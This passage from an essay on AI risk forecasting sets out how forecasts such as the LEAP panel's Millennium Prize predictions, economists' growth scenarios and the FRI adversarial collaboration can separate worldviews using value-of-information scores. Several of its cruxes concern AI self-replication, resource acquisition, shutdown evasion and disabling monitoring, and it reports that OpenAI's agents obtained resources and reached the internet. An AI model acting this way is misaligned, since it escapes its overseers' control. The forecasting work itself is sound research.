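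The contrast between long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence for this explanation. Two groups who reasoned perfectly would produce the same pattern if they agreed about the next few years but disagreed about what superintelligence would do. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because holding a composite hypothesis wouldn't make someone misjudge what other people believe.

Both explanations may be partly right, since people can have little evidence that distinguishes their views and also handle it badly. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the four months tested the effect of arguments much more than the effect of new AI systems.

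### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The panel's 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry employees and policy specialists. Narayanan coauthored the study.

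| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| By 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

Ten months after the panel's results came out, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are fatally flawed. This was only the second of the seven Millennium problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, overshadowed it the same day.

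The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". The Institute now wants mathematicians to develop a human understanding of the argument, and it is in no hurry to evaluate the proof for the prize.

An expert at the upper quartile had given such an event a 50% chance by 2030, and one at the lower quartile had given it 10%. The outcome favours the more bullish expert by a factor of 5, or about 2.3 bits. Here too, releases are fairly strong evidence for one person's view of AI progress over another's.

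Forecasts hardly differed between professions, though. For questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of cases, when chance alone would produce about 5%. As evidence that computer scientists understand AI better than economists, the proof would therefore have a Bayes factor near 1. The large differences were between individuals within each profession.

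The experts' written reasons were mostly about mathematics and the pace of AI. Many with high forecasts cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes. Others pointed to the Olympiad gold medals. A mathematician with a low forecast objected that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Another expert with a low forecast quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. The outcome counts against these last two arguments, but neither is an argument that AI is safe.

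#### Whether worried experts forecast differently

The panel's first three surveys covered AI progress, scientific uses, and adoption and social effects. They don't show whether the experts with high forecasts also feared catastrophe. Murphy and colleagues did record an indirect clue, which is whether each expert had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has long taken existential risk seriously. They counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk as having such ties.

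This group made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the people invited. When Murphy and colleagues reduced its weight to correct for this, the overall forecasts did not change meaningfully. That suggests experts who are probably more worried than average don't forecast AI progress very differently from other experts.

The test isn't very sensitive. Reweighting cut the group's share by 16 percentage points, to 12%. If its members' forecasts were 20 points higher than everyone else's, the average would fall by only about 3 points. A moderate difference could therefore go unnoticed in the overall results.

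#### Reactions to the proof

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not think it meant AGI had arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and argues that current AI could not have done it alone.

How much credit Alpöge deserves matters for whether AI can replace mathematicians, but not for the panel's question, which also counted substantial assistance. The proof favours someone who gave such assistance a 50% chance by 2030 over a sceptic who gave it 10%, by the same factor of 5. Without an earlier forecast from Marcus, nobody can calculate how far the proof counts against his view. He may be right that the proof is compatible with his view, but it could still have been unlikely under that view.

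Forecasts of closely related achievements moved sharply. Mowshowitz quotes a report that a prediction market's probability of someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. (P versus NP, also a Millennium problem, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) A rise from 5% to 50% requires a Bayes factor of 19, or more than four bits. Mowshowitz considered the rise an overreaction, and thought the probability should have started above 5%. Still, a release can evidently be strong evidence about the next release, even for people who disagree about what AI will eventually do to humanity.

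### Economists' forecasts of growth

The surveys so far make it hard to separate disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about their consequences. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, designed a survey to do this. They questioned economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about three scenarios for 2030:

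- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotic taxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or even days.

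Respondents gave each scenario a probability and then forecast the American economy under each. Their answers have the structure of a composite hypothesis, with the scenarios as sub-hypotheses and their probabilities as weights.

On average, the economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%. But even in the rapid scenario, they expected annual growth of only 3.5%. The median respondent in every group expected 2.5% overall.

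Karger and colleagues then split the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy into two parts. The larger part came from different forecasts within the scenarios, which reflect different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The rest came from the different probabilities experts gave the scenarios, which reflect disagreement about how fast AI would advance. Karger and colleagues contrast this with the economist Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement.

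An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% after rapid progress and 2.2% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a probability of 20% and the other 40%, their overall forecasts are 2.46% and 2.72%, a difference of 0.26 percentage points. Now suppose both give it 20%, but one expects growth of 8% after rapid progress instead of 3.5%. Their forecasts are then 2.46% and 3.36%, a difference of 0.9 percentage points.

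If a release convinced both pairs that rapid progress had arrived, the first pair would agree completely, but the gap between the second pair would widen from 0.9 points to 4.5. Impressive releases might similarly make real economists disagree more about growth, since their overall forecasts cluster fairly tightly but their range of plausible outcomes widens in the rapid scenario.

Of these records, this one comes closest to measuring the distinction between the probability of a capability and the probability of what follows from it. But the result doesn't transfer directly to catastrophe. The scenarios explain little of the disagreement about growth partly because most economists expect even rapid progress to change growth by only about a percentage point. If someone thinks rapid progress would probably be fatal and slow progress fairly safe, their risk estimate depends heavily on the scenario.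 In a group with many such people, differences over the pace of AI could explain much more of the disagreement about risk.

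## Choosing observations that would separate the worldviews

The economists disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to growth than about how soon it would arrive. If something similar is true of catastrophe, people who want to settle the argument should look for observations other than benchmark scores. They can rank possible observations in advance if both sides write down a few probabilities. In two Forecasting Research Institute projects of this kind, researchers looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of AI risk, and gave each one a numerical score.

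### Value of information

The value of information (VOI) of a question is the amount by which someone expects its answer to change their own risk estimate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, calculate it as

VOI = P(event) × D(risk if it happens, current risk) + P(no event) × D(risk if it doesn't, current risk)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same quantity as expected evidence. For a new risk q and a current risk p, it is

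D(q, p) = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In one example, Alice thinks there is a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her risk estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The value of information (VOI) from asking whether it will happen is 0.015 bits. If she knew for certain whether the catastrophe would occur, she would gain 0.72 bits, so the question gives her about 2% of the most she could learn.

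This percentage of the maximum is useful for comparing people with very different estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% must, to be consistent, see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, so all their questions look nearly uninformative when measured in bits.

Rosenberg and colleagues also describe two invented cruxes that are about as informative as the best question for a typical participant in their study. The last four rows of the table follow from their numbers.

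| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current risk | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Bayes factor if it happens | 5.0 against catastrophe | 3.5 for catastrophe |
| Bayes factor if it doesn't | 1.3 for catastrophe | 2.5 against catastrophe |
| VOI | 0.042 bits | 0.008 bits |
| Share of maximum | 5% | 9.5% |

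The concerned forecaster's odds of catastrophe would fall from 1:3 to about 1:15, which requires a Bayes factor of 5 against catastrophe. In effect, this forecaster gives the event a 25% chance if no catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if one is. The two columns concern different events, one reassuring and one alarming, so they don't show two people interpreting the same news in opposite ways.

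These Bayes factors compare catastrophe with no catastrophe within one person's beliefs, and are not factors between the two people's views.

### Value of discrimination

A second score, the value of discrimination (VOD), measures how much an answer should narrow the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by adding the divergences in both directions, which for risk estimates a and b simplifies to

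disagreement = (a − b) × log₂(odds of a / odds of b)

VOD = disagreement now − [p × disagreement if it happens + (1 − p) × disagreement if it doesn't]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative one means they should expect to disagree more.

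Suppose one person puts the risk at 60% and another at 1%, but only because the first is 99% sure AGI is coming and the second is 99% sure it isn't. Both would say 60% if AGI came. Their disagreement is now 4.3 bits. It would vanish if AGI arrived and grow to 5.1 bits if the second person became certain that it never would. The compromise probability that AGI arrives is 50%, so the VOD is 1.7 bits, or 40% of the disagreement.

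The VOD can be positive only if the two people give the event different probabilities, which is also the condition for a Bayes factor between their views to differ from 1. If they give it the same probability, conservation of expected evidence implies that any narrowing of their disagreement after one answer must be offset by widening after the other.

### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and a journal version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The 22 participants were split evenly between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew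 AI well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the reaction of politicians and the public to AI that spring.

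The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 37 of them. The table gives each group's median probability for some of these events. The fourth column is the ratio of the two medians, and the last is the share of their disagreement that the median pair of opponents should expect to resolve by learning the answer.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Bayes factor if it happens | Disagreement removed |
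|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 for concerned | 5.4% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 4 for concerned | 2.8% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software unasked | 10% | 2% | 5 for concerned | 1.6% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 2.5 for concerned | 0.1% |
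| US law requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 for concerned | 0.0% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 1.1 for sceptics | −1.0% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 2 for sceptics | −1.6% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6.7 for concerned | −10.3% |

The best crux is expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement. In the pair behind this figure, the sceptic put the risk at 0.20% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the concerned participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic's estimate would barely change, so they would disagree more. If evaluators didn't find them by the deadline, the concerned participant would go down to 19.4%. Using the compromise probability of 22% that evaluators find the abilities, the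 expected gap is about one percentage point smaller than the current one. Several such cruxes might remove more, but their shares can't be added because the events are related and nobody forecast them in combination.

An undecided observer could learn much more than this from the same question. Using the group medians, the abilities appearing would favour the concerned group's forecast by a Bayes factor of 25, and their not appearing would favour the sceptics' forecast by a factor of 1.3. If the concerned forecast is right, the expected evidence is 0.86 bits, about 20 times as much as from a release in the running example. But individuals differed less than the medians. The two people in the median pair gave the event probabilities of 31.5% and 15%, so its happening would give a Bayes factor of only 2.1 between them.

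A question can produce a large Bayes factor between forecasts without being relevant to catastrophe. The groups disagreed sharply about whether the United States would require testing, but the median participant on each side would not have changed their risk estimate after learning the answer. Such a law would show that the concerned group understood American politics better. A useful crux must have a different probability under each view and also be connected to the risk.

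The question about the alignment researchers shows how resolving a crux can widen a disagreement. The concerned group would be greatly reassured if those researchers became less worried, and slightly more worried if they didn't. Most sceptics didn't care what the researchers thought. Since both groups expected the researchers not to change their minds, the most likely result was a wider gap between the groups.

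#### Capabilities as cruxes

The mathematics question directly tests the claim about capability releases, because the participants answered it three years before the Riemann proof. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. If the judges accept that Claude supplied key pieces of the proof, the result favours the sceptics' forecast by a factor of 2. The typical concerned participant expected the answer to provide 0.3% of the information they could gain about catastrophe, and the typical sceptic expected none.

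These were ten-minute forecasts by a few people, and a proof in 2026 may have surprised them more than one in 2029 would have. But the forecasts make it hard to argue that an event of this kind should obviously have changed the sceptics' minds.

Some capability questions separated the groups better, including the ones about robotics and about AI that writes better AI. One reason most separated them poorly is that the groups agreed about long-run capabilities. The median concerned participant gave an 88% probability, and the median sceptic 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

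Economic effects were no better at separating the worldviews. Many participants thought 4% growth in the US would not be very surprising, or had little to do with AI risk. They also made forecasts about a much more dramatic event, a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. If that happened, ten of the 22 would raise their risk estimates, eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

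#### The best crux since 2023

The best crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The evaluators would have to see these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation.

In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained resources and got onto the internet. These incidents are evidence about models' ability to acquire resources and about how well developers can contain their agents. They don't settle this question by themselves, because it requires an evaluating organisation to conclude that models have all three abilities.

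Even if evaluators clearly found these abilities, people could still disagree about what the finding meant for AI risk. One sceptic pointed out that models might have the abilities "only barely", and that finding them would probably lead people to work harder on safety. Some concerned participants would have been reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time, while others would have worried that dangerous AI was arriving sooner.

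### Conditional Trees

The participants in the adversarial collaboration may have missed better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees gave their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would change this probability a lot. Next, the interviewees imagined that the event had happened and named another for a later date, repeating this step to build a chain of warning signs.

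McCaslin and colleagues turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their risk estimates. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

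The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and an ineffectual response to them, gave the superforecasters an average of 6.3% of the maximum information. A question about AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, gave them 3.6%. The best platform question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved superintelligence alignment, gave 0.28%, and another about human-machine intelligence parity gave 0.14%. In a larger set of platform questions, nearly half concerned the acceleration of AI, compared with 36% of the interview questions, and only 7% concerned harms, compared with 20%.

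The ninefold gain is encouraging but rests on eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The baseline is also low, since people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them and don't try to maximise VOI. A question with a high VOI may also fail to separate two worldviews. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that experts cared more than superforecasters about whether AI was aligned, so a question that is informative for one group may not change the other's views.

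### Asking better questions

A good search for distinguishing observations starts with the sub-hypotheses that the worldviews weight most differently. In the running example, these may be about alignment rather than speed. Suppose the high-risk view gives "alignment is hard" 80% weight and the low-risk view gives it 20%. Suppose also that evaluators check whether a system that can do a researcher's job tries to disable its monitoring, and that the probability of finding such attempts is 60% if alignment is hard and 15% if it is easy.

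The marginal likelihood of finding such attempts is 51% under the high-risk view and 24% under the low-risk view, so finding them favours the high-risk view by a factor of 2.1. Finding none favours the low-risk view by a factor of 1.6. If the high-risk view is true, the expected evidence for it is 0.24 bits, more than five times the amount expected from the next system's release. The cap on the total also rises from 2 to 4. If alignment is hard, the expected evidence for that narrower claim is 0.77 bits, so it makes sense to report the result for that claim first and then work out what it implies for the worldviews.

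This question takes a capability as given and is about how the system behaves. The same approach works for institutions. "Will the government regulate AI?" is ambiguous because, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, strict rules might reduce the danger but might also be a sign that AI had become alarming. A better question would be "If evaluators report that a model can evade shutdown, will its developer withhold it for at least three months?" The alarming discovery is now part of the condition, so the answer is mostly about the developer's response. But the question provides no evidence if the condition is never met.

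Vague wording can make a question on a good topic useless. Given a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine an AI defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically counts. Both groups thought it important whether AIs would tend to seek power and preserve themselves. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such tendencies had no value for the median participant in either group, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce.

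Precise wording also carries a risk, which consciousness researchers have met in their adversarial collaborations. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* explains that researchers who insist on a test for which every theory makes a prediction may end up testing something peripheral to the theories. Some theories also need extra assumptions to predict anything, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Worldviews about AI face the same problem, and the Olympiad bet was arguably an example.

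People on both sides should also record how they expect to update by writing down the probability of the event, their risk estimate if it happens, and their risk estimate if it doesn't. They can then check beforehand that these numbers obey conservation of expected evidence.

Without such a record, it is hard to tell whether anyone changed their mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

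### When the decisive evidence comes too late

Habryka expected the evidence that separates his view from a calmer one to arrive only when everyone might be about to die. The sceptics' forecasts give this worry some support, because they suggest that even large disasters might not bring the two sides to agree. One question described an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by another that kills at least 100,000 or does $10 billion. If both happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%.

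People should therefore consider timing when they rank observations. Suppose one test would provide 0.5 bits but has only a 40% chance of resolving while there is still time to act, and another would provide 0.25 bits and has a 90% chance. The first provides 0.2 useful bits on average and the second 0.225, so the weaker test is slightly better. Most of the cruxes from 2023 have a deadline of 2030, which is a problem if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could replace the best AI researchers in 2027. Earlier deadlines would produce evidence sooner, though it would be weaker.

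Behavioural tests can't detect an AI that pretends perfectly until it can win, but evidence about how well people understand AI might. The median concerned participant's risk estimate would have fallen from 25% to 8% if researchers had built a capable language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and had strong theoretical reasons to trust the result. Several concerned participants said the theory mattered most, because it would mean researchers understood what goes on inside such models. The median sceptic's estimate would not have changed, so this kind of evidence could persuade worried people, but not sceptics, that they are wrong.

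People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies and a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Two camps that can't find a decisive observation could still agree in advance that a developer should stop deploying a model if evaluators find that it can evade shutdown. The concerned group would expect to need that rule sooner, while the sceptics forecast only a 1% chance of needing it by 2030, so they should give up little by accepting it.
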